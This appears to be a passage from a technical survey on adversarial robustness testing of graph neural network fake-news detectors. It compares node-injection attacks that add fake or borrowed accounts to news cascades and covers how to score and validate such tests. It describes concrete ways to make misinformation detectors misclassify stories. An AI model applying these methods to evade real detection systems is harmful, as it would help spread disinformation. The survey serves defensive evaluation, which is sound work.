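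4. Add the new answers to the data, refit the regression and repeat.

The attack first searches for a single change that flips the verdict. If it finds none within the queries allotted to that step, it keeps the most damaging change and searches for a second. A cascade whose verdict is easy to flip therefore uses only part of the query budget.

When nodes have numerical features, the regression uses them after one round of averaging, as in the earlier message-passing example. The averaging needs no training and does not depend on the detector's architecture.

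For the fake news test, Wan and colleagues took the Vosoughi cascades, dropped those with fewer than five nodes and balanced the three labels (true, false and mixed), which left 4,746 cascades. The detector was a three-layer GCN. The attack reduced its effectiveness by a third. Since they count successes only among graphs that the model first classified correctly, this appears to mean that the attack changed about a third of the correct classifications.

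Random search also did reasonably well, which they attribute to the small size of the cascades. It probably also helped that a fixed rule sets each new account's features, so the attacker decides only where to attach the account. In a 58-node cascade, one account with one link can go in only 58 places, and random search soon tries them all. In the UPFD test with borrowed accounts, the same cascade has 17.9 million possible links.

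The added accounts almost never attached to the original tweet. They attached to accounts at the edge of the cascade. GCN's fixed weights offer a partial explanation. In one layer, a neighbour $u$ contributes to node $v$ with weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}$$

where both degrees include the new link. If a new account attaches to an account that previously had one link, this weight is $1/\sqrt{2\times3}\approx0.41$. If it attaches to a root that had 44 links, the weight is $1/\sqrt{2\times46}\approx0.10$. A change at the root then spreads to many more nodes, as Wan and colleagues point out, so the weights alone don't settle which position is better. Their GCN also uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature across all nodes. A single account can therefore set part of the summary by itself, which mean pooling would prevent.

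Their results on other graphs show that a tester with full access should still run a gradient-free attack, because a gradient attack alone can make a model look far more robust than it is. On PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, GCN started at 71.7% accuracy. A greedy gradient attack lowered this to 50.6%, random search to 19.5% and GRABNEL to 10.8%. On COLLAB, which has larger and much denser graphs, random search lowered accuracy only from 79.7% to 67.0%, while the gradient attack and GRABNEL both lowered it to about 36%.

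The choice of search method matters more when the budget is tight. With a generous budget on PROTEINS, GRABNEL did no better than a random search that also adds one change at a time. When Wan and colleagues cut the budget to a thirtieth, about one or two links in an average graph, GRABNEL lowered accuracy to 52.6% and the random search lowered it to 60.5%.

### One query for all the node vectors

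Kohli and Sikdar use a much cheaper method, called PEA. It runs the detector once, collects the final node vectors in a matrix $Z$, and links the new nodes to the existing ones with weights

$$A_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\ \Delta\, u\, v^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

Here $u$ is the eigenvector of $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$ with the largest eigenvalue, $v$ spreads the weight evenly over the new nodes, and $\Delta$ sets the budget. Kohli and Sikdar prove that links of this form (before the negative ones are cut off) change the node vectors of a simplified linear network as much as the budget allows, if the attacker knows the network's weights. Using $Z$ in place of those weights is an approximation.

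In the five-account example, one round of message passing gives N, A, B, C, D and E the values 1.5, 3, 1, 6, 7 and 2. Because each node has only one number, $u$ is this list scaled to unit length. A single new account with $\Delta=1$ then gets links of weight 0.70 to D, 0.60 to C, 0.30 to A, 0.20 to E, 0.15 to N and 0.10 to B. No repost tree has an account with fractional links to every other node. A variant of the attack keeps only the largest entries as ordinary links, and keeping just one would attach the account to D.

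Kohli and Sikdar did not test news cascades. Their nearest dataset is IMDB-BINARY, which contains small networks of actors. On this dataset, GIN, a message-passing network that sums over neighbours, had an accuracy of 71.3% before the attack. Their attack lowered it, but adding more nodes did not always lower it further. The attack moves the node vectors as far as it can without aiming at a particular class, so it sometimes makes the model more likely to classify a graph correctly.

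Architecture made a large difference on the citation network Cora, where adding 5% more nodes lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points for GIN, 39 for GCN and only 3 for GraphSAGE. When Kohli and Sikdar made GIN average over neighbours as GraphSAGE does, its accuracy dropped by only 5 points. The new nodes in these tests had all-zero features. GraphSAGE lost 55 points when the new nodes had random positive features, and 9 when their features were copied from randomly chosen existing nodes. Copying is closer to borrowing real accounts, but an attacker would pick the accounts that do the most damage, so GraphSAGE may be less resistant on news than the 9-point loss suggests.

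PEA needs only one query, but it also needs the node vectors, which a service that returns one verdict per story would not reveal to an outsider. A developer can read them easily, so PEA is a quick first check.

### Planning on surrogate models

The attack by Zhu and colleagues, GAFSI, targets UPFD cascades directly. It first trains a surrogate graph network on cascades and averages the gradient of the wrong class's output over the $N-1$ existing sharers of a story:

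$$w=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{v}\frac{\partial f_{\text{wrong}}}{\partial x_v}, \qquad s_u = x_u\cdot w$$

An account $u$ gets a high score $s_u$ if its features point in the direction that favours the wrong answer. The attack shortlists the accounts with the highest scores, then uses a second surrogate, trained on a graph of users and stories, to choose among them. Each chosen account makes one new post, which the attack attaches where the first surrogate's gradient is largest. For detectors that use the text of posts, the attack also copies the text of an existing post into the new one.

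Zhu and colleagues describe a single data split for the detectors and the surrogates, which suggests that they trained both on the same labelled stories. A real outside attacker would rarely have the platform's training set, so this setup gives the attacker more access than "black-box" may suggest.

The table shows the share of stories that each detector misclassified before and after the attack.

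| Detector | Politifact, fake | Politifact, real | Gossipcop, fake | Gossipcop, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 26% → 98% | 10% → 72% | 2% → 85% | 5% → 84% |
| GraphSAGE | 26% → 96% | 13% → 86% | 2% → 68% | 5% → 68% |
| GAT | 27% → 48% | 14% → 52% | 2% → 75% | 6% → 64% |
| BiGCN | 21% → 91% | 10% → 92% | 4% → 63% | 5% → 78% |

GAT held up best on Politifact by a wide margin. On Gossipcop it lost that advantage, and the attack misled it about fake stories more often than it misled GraphSAGE. BiGCN is hard to compare with the other three because its version used the text of the posts as features, while theirs used the accounts' histories. The attack on BiGCN depended heavily on the copied text. In a separate test on Politifact, new posts with no text raised BiGCN's error rate from 12% to 14%, randomly copied text raised it to 20%, and text that the surrogate selected raised it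 to 91%.

Adding the same number of accounts at random did much less damage. On fake Politifact stories, GraphSAGE's error rose from 26% to 35% and GCN's from 26% to 29%. On Gossipcop, none of the three UPFD detectors got more than one percentage point worse. By contrast, Foth and colleagues' random search lowered Graphormer's accuracy on Gossipcop to 61.5% with a tenth of the budget. The two studies tested different detectors, and they also used "random" differently. Zhu and colleagues report the average over ten random attacks, while a random search keeps the most damaging of its many attempts. A "random" baseline is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

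Zhu and colleagues also varied where the new accounts attach:

| Detector on Politifact | All at the root | Random places | Places chosen by gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 79% | 37% | 84% |
| GraphSAGE | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| GAT | 48% | 48% | 50% |

Where the accounts are attached hardly matters for GraphSAGE and GAT, which fits the earlier evidence that the choice of account matters more than its place in the tree, but it matters a great deal for GCN. Attaching everything to the root also works nearly as well as using the chosen places, whereas GRABNEL attached accounts to Twitter cascades away from the root. The budgets could explain this difference, since Wan and colleagues add a few accounts while Zhu and colleagues double the number of sharers. The pooling or the account features could also explain it, and neither study separates these causes.

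### Simulating groups of accounts

In the user-post graph that Wang and colleagues attack, the detector classifies the post nodes. The Politifact graph has 276,277 users, 581 posts and 1,074,890 links, and they attack 62 of the posts. They pick existing users to play the controlled accounts:

| Simulated group | Which users | Accounts on Politifact | Accounts on Gossipcop | New links per account |
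| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bots | One link | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborgs | More than 10 links | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Paid workers | More than 20 links, all to real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

If every account uses its full allowance, the accounts add 350 links to the Politifact graph, or about 0.03% of its total. Three cooperating agents, one for each group, use deep Q-learning to learn which links to add. They receive a reward of 1 when a surrogate model with the same architecture as the detector misclassifies the target, and −1 when it doesn't.

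The main results come from indirect attacks, in which accounts that have already shared the target post share other posts, and message passing carries the effect back to the target. On fake Politifact stories, these attacks had a success rate of 92% against GCN, 33% against GAT and 28% against GraphSAGE, compared with 45%, 14% and 13% when links were added at random. Attacks on GCN also had the highest success rate on real Politifact stories and on both real and fake Gossipcop stories. The percentage improvements in the paper's text can't be compared across datasets because they are calculated relative to the new rate for Politifact and the old rate for Gossipcop.

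Wang and colleagues attribute GCN's vulnerability to its weighted mean, which a few altered neighbours can shift substantially. That can't be the whole explanation, since GraphSAGE also averages over neighbours. Another possible cause is that GCN's weights depend on how many links each neighbour has. When an account with one link shares a second post, its weight in the target's update falls by about 18%. The indirect attack therefore changes both the account's vector and its weight in a GCN, but only its vector in GraphSAGE, which uses a plain mean.

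Paid workers did more damage than bots or cyborgs with the same budget. Widely shared stories were harder to get misclassified. With ten paid workers on Politifact, attacks against GCN succeeded on 30% of fake stories with fewer than ten shares and 6% of those with at least 100. The number of attackers was fixed, so each one had less influence on a popular story. Zhu and colleagues used larger budgets for more popular stories and still found them harder to get misclassified, although the effect was weaker for cascades than for the user-post graph.

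### From the user-post graph to cascades

The indirect attack has no exact counterpart in UPFD. Each cascade is a separate graph, so an account that shares another story adds no link to the target's cascade. The account could change its own features over time, because UPFD encodes recent tweets, but Wang and colleagues hold the features fixed. Their direct attack, in which an account shares the target story itself, is much closer to node injection.

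Zhu and colleagues tested how well such attacks transfer. They reran the method of Wang and colleagues on a user-post graph, had the users it chose share the target, and placed those shares at random in the cascade. On fake Gossipcop stories, the attack reached 63% against the GCN that used the user-post graph, but raised the error of the UPFD version of GCN only from 2% to 5%. Errors for the UPFD detectors rose more on Politifact, from 26% to 39% for GCN, from 26% to 56% for GraphSAGE and from 27% to 31% for GAT.

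The success rates from the user-post graph are therefore poor estimates for whole cascades. The finding that accounts with a credible history do more damage seems more likely to apply to cascades, because a UPFD detector also uses sharers' histories to classify a story.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* proposes MonTi, an attack that also targets nodes in a larger graph and is designed to get several of them misclassified together. It outperformed earlier injection attacks on five graphs. MonTi uses a transformer to generate the new nodes and links, but this transformer is part of the attack, not the detector under test.

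### Attacking a story through its community

Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier attacks focus too narrowly on the target. Their method, SI2AF, first sorts users and posts into nested communities. It searches for the grouping with the lowest structural entropy, roughly the number of bits needed to describe the next step of a random walk through the graph. The attacker's accounts can then share the target fake story or other stories from its community, whether real or fake.

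Including the other fake stories in the reward helps the agents learn, because an agent rewarded only when the detector's label for the target flips may go a long time without a reward. SI2AF gives a reward of 1 if the label flips and otherwise a reward equal to the fraction of the other fake stories that the detector gets wrong.

On fake Gossipcop stories, sharing only the target gave success rates of 85% for GAT, 74% for GCN, 10% for GraphSAGE and 28% for BiGCN. With all three kinds of sharing, the rates were 90%, 87%, 21% and 60%. BiGCN gained the most, which suggests that a test limited to direct sharing could seriously overestimate its robustness. On fake Politifact stories, the full attack was much weaker, at 41% for GAT and GraphSAGE, 31% for GCN and 28% for BiGCN. (Zeng and colleagues also retrain the detectors on attacked graphs, which is a question of defence.)

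### The same attack in three papers

Zhu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both reran the attack by Wang and colleagues on user-post graphs from the same two news sources. Their results for fake stories differ widely:

| Attack | Politifact: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Gossipcop: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, original | 92% | 33% | 28% | 64% | 21% | 36% |
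| Rerun by Zhu and colleagues | 97% | 43% | 56% | 63% | 21% | 31% |
| Rerun by Zeng and colleagues | 21% | 30% | 35% | 78% | 80% | 13% |
| SI2AF, Zeng and colleagues | 31% | 41% | 41% | 87% | 90% | 21% |

On Politifact, GCN was the easiest model to fool in the tests by Zhu and colleagues but the hardest in those by Zeng and colleagues. One likely reason is that the two trained detectors had opposite biases, since a fake story is harder to pass off as real when the detector already tends to answer "fake". In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, GCN tended to answer "fake", misclassifying only 9% of fake stories but 36% of real ones after random changes. The GCN that Zhu and colleagues trained on their user-post graph tended to answer "real", misclassifying 20% of fake stories and 4% of real ones before any attack.

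That doesn't account for GAT on Gossipcop, where the rates are 21%, 21% and 80%, and the disagreement has no clear explanation. Wang and colleagues used indirect attacks for their main results, but found in a separate test that direct attacks worked much better against GAT. Zeng and colleagues describe the rerun attack as linking accounts directly to the target, which could explain their higher rate. But Zhu and colleagues also linked accounts directly and got 21%. The budgets also differ, and the detectors may have been trained differently.

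### How the message-passing networks compare

The studies agree that small or plausible-looking changes can mislead all four common networks, and that deliberately chosen accounts do far more damage than random ones. GCN is the most consistently vulnerable. It lost a third of its effectiveness in the Twitter test, had the highest attack success rates in Wang and colleagues' main results, and did worst of the UPFD detectors in three of the four groups that Zhu and colleagues tested. Zeng and colleagues' Politifact results are the main exception.

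Beyond that, the networks' order of robustness varies. GAT was the most robust network on Politifact cascades, but SI2AF fooled it more often than it fooled any other network on real Politifact stories and fake Gossipcop ones. Against GraphSAGE, SI2AF had a success rate of only 21% on fake Gossipcop stories, while GAFSI reached 68% on cascades from the same source. BiGCN appears in only two of the studies, with very different results.

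Some of these gaps are also small in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues attacked 62 Politifact posts, so the difference between 33% for GAT and 28% for GraphSAGE is at most about three posts. The large gap between GAT and GraphSAGE in the GAFSI test on Politifact is much harder to attribute to chance, because that test covers about 110 fake stories. The architecture still might not be the cause. Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack ten times for each story, which doesn't show how much the result would change if they retrained the detector.

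A low success rate in a surrogate test may mean that GAT is robust on Politifact, or that the surrogate did not closely match how GAT responds. An attack designed for GAT with full access to the model would help distinguish between these explanations.

None of the five studies tests an attack on a graph transformer. GCAN, one of the detectors that Zeng and colleagues test, is the closest, because it uses attention between a story's text and the users who shared it. The SI2AF attack made GCAN misclassify 34% of fake Politifact stories and 88% of fake Gossipcop ones, so this attention did not reliably protect it. GAT's results are no better a guide to how graph transformers would perform, because GAT's attention covers only direct neighbours.

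The random search by Foth and colleagues is a basic gradient-free test for graph transformers on news cascades. GRABNEL could provide a stronger test without any relaxation, since it needs only the detector's output probabilities. It would have to search over which accounts to add as well as where to attach them, because it currently fixes each new account's features. SAN would be the natural model to test first, since the gradient attack on it failed to beat random search on Gossipcop.

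## Scoring a model and checking that the attack was strong enough

After an attack, the tester knows whether the detector classified each altered cascade correctly. The way these results are combined into a score can change which of two models looks more robust. The score also depends on how well the attack searched for changes that fool the detector, since a weak attack makes any model look robust.

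### Adversarial accuracy and success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test cascades that a model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack with budget $\Delta$:

$$c(\Delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f_\theta(\tilde G_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $\tilde G_i$ is the altered version of cascade $i$ that the attack returns, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the bracket is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Plotting $c(\Delta)$ against $\Delta$ gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy.

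The success rate is the share of targeted cascades that the model misclassifies after the attack. Some studies count only cascades that the model classified correctly before the attack, while others also include those it already got wrong.

Suppose a tester attacks two detectors, P and Q, on the same ten stories. The table shows the smallest number of added accounts that flips each verdict.

| Story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
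| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | over 3 | over 3 |
| Q | already wrong | 1 | over 3 | already wrong | already wrong | 3 | over 3 | already wrong | over 3 | over 3 |

These results give the following scores:

| Added accounts | Accuracy: P | Q | Success rate, stories first right: P | Q | Success rate, all stories: P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
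| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 17% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 80% | 33% | 80% | 60% |

With one added account, P has the higher accuracy, but an attacker is more likely to overturn one of its correct verdicts. An operator who wants as many correct verdicts as possible would choose P at this budget. With two accounts, Q does better on every score, so a comparison at a single budget can mislead.

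Counting earlier errors gives Q a success rate of 40% before anyone has attacked it. With one account the rate is 50%, although the attack flipped only one of the six stories that Q first got right. If a study reports the error rate before the attack, $e_0$, and after it, $e_1$, a reader can remove the earlier errors:

$$s=\frac{e_1-e_0}{1-e_0}$$

In tests by Zhu and colleagues on fake Politifact stories, the attack raised GAT's error rate from 27% to 48% and GCN's from 26% to 98%. Assuming the attack never turned a wrong verdict into a right one, it flipped about 29% of the initially correct verdicts for GAT and about 97% for GCN.

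A success rate that counts only nodes the model classified correctly before the attack can hide a useless model, so it should be reported with the model's clean accuracy. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) attacked only such nodes. One of the models it tested was GNNGuard, a defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard removed every link, so changing the links could not mislead it, and all the attacks had a success rate of zero.

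### When to stop using the graph

To compare whole curves, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* measures the area between a model's curve and the accuracy of an MLP that ignores the links:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

The area ends at $b_0$, the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to the MLP's. Beyond that point, an operator would do better to discard the graph. The study scales the result so that 0% means matching the MLP and 100% means perfect accuracy at every budget.

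This baseline works when the attack changes only links. Node injection also adds features, so an MLP that averages the features of all the sharers would lose accuracy too. For cascades, a classifier that reads only the news text is a better baseline, since added accounts cannot affect it. The best text classifiers that Dou and colleagues tested reached 76.47% accuracy on Politifact and 85.76% on Gossipcop. Under attack at a 10% budget, Graphormer's accuracy was 67% on Politifact and 38% on Gossipcop. The test samples differ, so the Politifact gap may not be real, but on Gossipcop an operator facing this attack would clearly get better accuracy from the text alone.

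### How much 50 cascades can show

If the first 50 test cascades, the ones that Foth and colleagues attack, are a random sample of the stories a detector will meet, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ cascades is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Graphormer's 67% on Politifact, this is $\sqrt{0.67\times0.33/50}\approx0.067$. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 13 points, so it runs from 54% to 80%. Attacking all 220 Politifact test cascades would narrow it to about 6 points either way. An accuracy of 67% on all 3,825 Gossipcop test cascades would have an interval of only 1.5 points either way, but the attack would take about 76 times as much computation as it does now. (Near 0% or 100% this formula breaks down. For 49 right out of 50, the Wilson interval, which stays within those limits, runs from about 90% to 99.6%.)

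The paper reports 67.0% with a much smaller margin, ± 2.0, which is the standard deviation over four random seeds. Each cascade counts for two percentage points, so the four scores must be either 66, 66, 66 and 70 or 64, 68, 68 and 68. The highest and lowest runs therefore differ by two cascades. On Gossipcop, the same attack gave 38.0% ± 0.0 because all four runs left 19 of the 50 verdicts correct. The sampling interval there is still about 13 points either way.

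The code that Foth and colleagues released shows why the spread is so small. They trained each model once, saved the best version and loaded it for every attack. The attack file for Graphormer on Politifact produces 32 runs, one for each combination of seed and budget. The seed changes which links PRBCD tries, but the weights and the 50 cascades stay the same. The ± 2.0 therefore measures how much the result varies with the random choices in the search. More seeds would not show how the model does on other stories, or how a retrained Graphormer would do.

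The first 50 stories may also be unusually easy. GRIT classified 49 of the 50 unaltered Politifact stories correctly, whereas the best network that Dou and colleagues tested averaged 84.62% on its test set. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would get at least 49 of 50 right only about 0.3% of the time. GRIT may simply be much better than the older networks, but a random sample with equal numbers of true and fake stories would remove the doubt.

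### Comparing two models on the same cascades

At the 10% budget on Politifact, with all relaxations on, SAN's accuracy under attack was 83.5% and Graphormer's was 67.0%. If the two figures came from separate samples of 50, the 16.5-point difference would have a margin of error of ±16.6 points, so the interval would just include zero.

Both models faced the same stories, however, and some stories are easier to flip than others whatever the model. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by looking only at stories where exactly one model is right. If SAN alone is right on $b$ of them and Graphormer alone on $c$, the difference and its standard error are

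$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as $b$ to $c$ if each of these stories were equally likely to favour either model. The table rounds the accuracies to 42 and 34 right out of 50, a difference of 16 percentage points, and shows possible overlaps.

| Only SAN right | Only Graphormer right | Both wrong | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
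| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 ± 10 points | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 16 ± 13 points | 0.04 |
| 13 | 5 | 3 | 16 ± 16 points | 0.10 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 16 ± 19 points | 0.15 |

The same average scores for two models can be fairly strong evidence of a difference between them or hardly any, depending on whether the models fail on the same stories. The averages alone don't show which is the case, so testers should publish the result for every cascade. Comparing five transformers and a GCN also involves 15 pairs at each attack budget, and a few small p-values will turn up by chance.

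Showing that an attack works takes far fewer cascades than ranking models with similar scores. Graphormer's accuracy on Politifact fell from 92% to 67%, a loss of 12 or 13 correct verdicts out of fifty. Changes in the model's favour don't count because an attacker can always leave a cascade alone, and twelve changes in one direction have a p-value of about 0.0005. Fifty cascades are therefore plenty to show that Graphormer is vulnerable, but too few to rank models with similar scores.

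### Why every attack overestimates robustness

A model's true robust accuracy, $R(\Delta)$, is the share of cascades that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack tries only some of those changes, so on the same cascades

$$R(\Delta)\le c(\Delta)$$

When a verdict survives, either no damaging change exists or the search missed it. Unlike sampling error, this error always favours the model, and testing more cascades does not reduce it. (A certificate bounds robustness from below.)

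For very small budgets, the tester can try every possible attack. An average Gossipcop cascade has 58 places to attach an account, so testing one added account from a pool of 1,000 takes 58,000 predictions, or 2.9 million for 50 such cascades. This would give the exact robust accuracy against an attacker limited to that pool. Running PRBCD with the same pool would show how many prediction flips it misses.

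On citation networks, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* attacked single nodes with a greedy search that tries every possible link flip, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. Gradient methods rarely beat it. An attack on a cascade also only has to change one verdict, so a greedy search over a limited pool of candidate changes is a sensible addition.

### Taking the worst result over several attacks

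Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest accuracy across all attacks is the best estimate. Foth and colleagues plot the strongest of nine attacks at each budget. Changes found with smaller budgets also count at larger ones, because an attacker allowed five accounts may use only two. Accuracy should therefore never rise with the budget, and if it does, the search at the larger budget was too weak.

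For cascades, a tester can take the worst result for each story across attacks. Suppose one attack flips stories 1 to 4 out of ten and another flips stories 3 to 6. Each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they flip six stories and leave 40%. The same method works for random seeds. Averaging four runs gives the accuracy under a typical run, but counting a story as robust only if all four runs failed to flip it gives a tighter bound. Testers can't do this when one altered graph has to mislead the model on many nodes at once, as in most citation network tests.

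### Random search and transferred attacks

A gradient attack should at least outperform a random search that uses the same number of model evaluations. Foth and colleagues follow this rule. With more evaluations, the attack could do better simply because it made more attempts.

If random search still does better than the gradient attack, as it did for SAN on Gossipcop, the model may appear robust because the attack failed. The relevant uncertainty here is the spread over seeds, because the comparison is about which search did more damage to these particular cascades. Beating random search is only a minimum requirement, since a gradient attack that does so can still miss most of the damaging changes.

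Another quick check is a transfer attack, which takes cascades altered to fool one model and tests another model on them. If the altered cascades already exist, this takes only one prediction per cascade. Foth and colleagues recommend it as a first test before building a relaxation for a new transformer. On Gossipcop, attacks computed on other transformers transferred better than those computed on a GCN, and for some models the best transfer attack was the strongest attack tested.

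How well an attack transfers depends on the source model, the one used to compute it. Attacks computed on Graphormer and GRIT transferred well on some datasets, while attacks computed on GPS did little to Graphormer. Retraining the same source model can also change the result. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times from different starting weights and recorded its gradients for two possible links. The more damaging link had the larger gradient on average, 0.007 compared with 0.004, but the order could reverse in some retrained models. Transferring attacks from several retrained copies of the source model reduces this problem.

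### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* provides the best evidence that weak attacks give misleading results. It sorted 49 published defences for graph networks into categories. Before running any experiments, the researchers picked seven defences that covered the main categories. They then tuned each one to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. On two citation networks, with five data splits each, they compared attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN with adaptive attacks designed for each defence.

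The adaptive attacks lowered the area scores by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons. Almost half the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN. When the researchers tried the strongest attack on each model against the other models, the adaptive attack did the most damage in 15 of 16 cases.

SVD-GCN is a defence that replaces a graph's adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the broadest patterns of links. It can look stronger than it is because ordinary attacks waste their budget on links that this step filters out, and because gradients through the step are unstable. To attack it, the researchers replaced this step with an approximation that weights each candidate link by how well it fits the patterns that survive. The resulting attack took about three days to develop and pushed accuracy on the Cora ML citation network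 below 24% with a budget of 2% of the links. Attacks transferred from the other models would have missed much of this weakness, so passing a transfer test is weak evidence of robustness.

This matters for transformers with Laplacian encodings, whose gradients must also pass through a matrix decomposition. The relaxations by Foth and colleagues are adaptive in the same sense, but they are first attempts, and the history of SVD-GCN suggests that better ones are possible.

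### Evolutionary search against PRBCD

The attacks PRBCD finds are far from the worst case on some graphs. *EvA* compares it with an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients. The search keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a list of links to flip. In every generation, it tests them on the model, combines parts of the best ones and changes some links at random.

These are the accuracies of a GCN on CoraML, averaged over five data splits:

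| Budget, share of links | PRBCD | Evolutionary search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

Across the experiments, the evolutionary search lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. One reason is that a gradient estimates the effect of changing each link separately, but two changes that each look damaging can cancel out when an attacker makes both.

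Much of the advantage, however, comes from the search's objective. The search can directly minimise the number of correctly classified nodes, which a gradient method cannot do. In an ablation at the 10% budget, a basic version with a different objective lowered the model's accuracy only to 76.9%, a weaker result than PRBCD's. Switching the objective to accuracy lowered it to 48.3%, and better random changes lowered it further to 42.0%.

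This benefit disappears when the target is a single cascade, because its accuracy is either 0 or 1 and can't guide the search until the verdict flips. The closest comparison is the test on single nodes, where both methods used a margin between class scores. PRBCD did better when only one link could be changed, and the evolutionary search did better with two or more. With up to ten changes, PRBCD failed on 16 CoraML nodes and the evolutionary search failed on two. If cascades behave similarly, PRBCD may be adequate for a 2% budget on Gossipcop (about one account) but could miss many successful attacks at 10% on Politifact (about 13 accounts).

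A gradient attack that has stopped improving may just be stuck, so running PRBCD for longer is no substitute for trying a different attack. In *EvA*, PRBCD did not noticeably improve with more steps or when its block size was raised from 500 to 4 million links, while the evolutionary search kept getting stronger with a larger population. However, the basic version of the evolutionary search was slightly weaker on Ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger citation network, where it left accuracy at 66.9% with a 1% budget, compared with 66.3% for PRBCD.

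A version for cascades would be easy to build. Each candidate would be a short list of accounts and the places to attach them, and the search would maximise the wrong class's raw score minus the correct class's. The search would need many predictions, but each would run on an ordinary cascade rather than the enlarged graph that PRBCD has to process.

### Which targets and which trained model

Ngo and colleagues examined how much the rest of the test design matters. They ran seven attacks on ordinary and defended message-passing networks, using six datasets and 453,461 training runs. About 355,000 of those runs were used to choose the models' settings. For most datasets they used five data splits and three runs per split, with 50 target nodes in each run. All the tests used node classification, so the numbers do not carry over to cascades, but the problems the tests revealed could also occur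 there.

One of the seven attacks was a deliberately naive baseline that picks links using only each node's features and number of links. On three citation datasets, it was the weakest of the seven against ordinary networks, but it was the strongest against defended networks in 19 of 45 evasion settings. Most of the more elaborate attacks planned their changes on an undefended surrogate, which may explain why the baseline beat them in those settings, so the result doesn't show that they are worthless.

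Ngo and colleagues also ran PRBCD directly on defended models, and the results differed only marginally from those of the surrogate version. That seems to conflict with the 40% drop from adaptive attacks reported earlier. A likely explanation is that using a defended model's gradients is not enough when the defence makes them unreliable, and the earlier researchers repaired the gradients for each defence separately. The two studies also used different attacks, budgets and targets.

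The choice of target nodes had a large effect on the results. Many earlier studies chose some nodes by the model's confidence and others at random, which tends to leave out nodes with many links. Ngo and colleagues included ten of the best-connected nodes in every set of 50. Attacks on undefended networks misled the models on only 5% to 28% of these ten, even when the training data included the attacked graph. In news data, the counterpart to a node's number of links is probably the size of the cascade, since Wang and colleagues found that widely shared stories were harder to get misclassified. A single average over 50 cascades hides this difference, so testers should report results for small and large cascades separately.

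An attack's success rate also depends on the attacked model's settings. On two citation networks, one attack's success rate against GIN differed by an average of 15 percentage points between models tuned on validation data and models with fixed settings. The tuned models were generally more vulnerable on those two networks, but on a third, tuning sometimes made them more robust.

Foth and colleagues tuned every architecture but attacked only one trained model of each. Because there are only about 63 Politifact cascades to train on, another training run could produce a Graphormer with quite different weaknesses. They could have measured this variation without extra attack time by using each of their four seeds on a separately trained model. The reported spread would then include differences between training runs as well as randomness in the attack search.

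## What the tests show about each architecture

Foth and colleagues changed links in CLUSTER and Reddit Threads and added accounts to the UPFD news cascades. On CLUSTER, transformers were somewhat more robust than message-passing networks. On the news data, some transformers failed badly and a plain GCN was more robust than they were, so a model's robustness on one task poorly predicts its robustness on another.

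### Changed links on CLUSTER

A CLUSTER graph has about 117 nodes in six clusters. One node in each cluster is labelled, and the model has to assign the other nodes to clusters. An attack budget of 1% allows about 20 link changes in a graph with roughly 2,000 links. The table shows the share of nodes that three of the transformers classified correctly at this budget. In the last two columns, the attack could not change the links of the six labelled nodes.

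| Model | Unaltered | Random search | Strongest gradient attack | Random search, labelled nodes protected | Strongest gradient attack, labelled nodes protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

At small budgets, the transformers kept more of their accuracy than the message-passing networks tested on this dataset (GCN, GAT and GATv2, a later version of GAT). The advantage is modest. Changing twenty links still lowered the accuracy of the three transformers in the table by 22 to 35 points, and Foth and colleagues reported little variation in robustness across models in their 2024 workshop paper.

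Most of the changed links touched labelled nodes, according to a manual inspection of the altered graphs. This makes sense because the labelled nodes are the only evidence of which cluster has which label. A model could separate the six clusters perfectly and still get a whole cluster wrong if the attack had confused it about that cluster's labelled node. Protecting those nodes roughly halved the damage to Graphormer and SAN and reduced it by more than half for GRIT.

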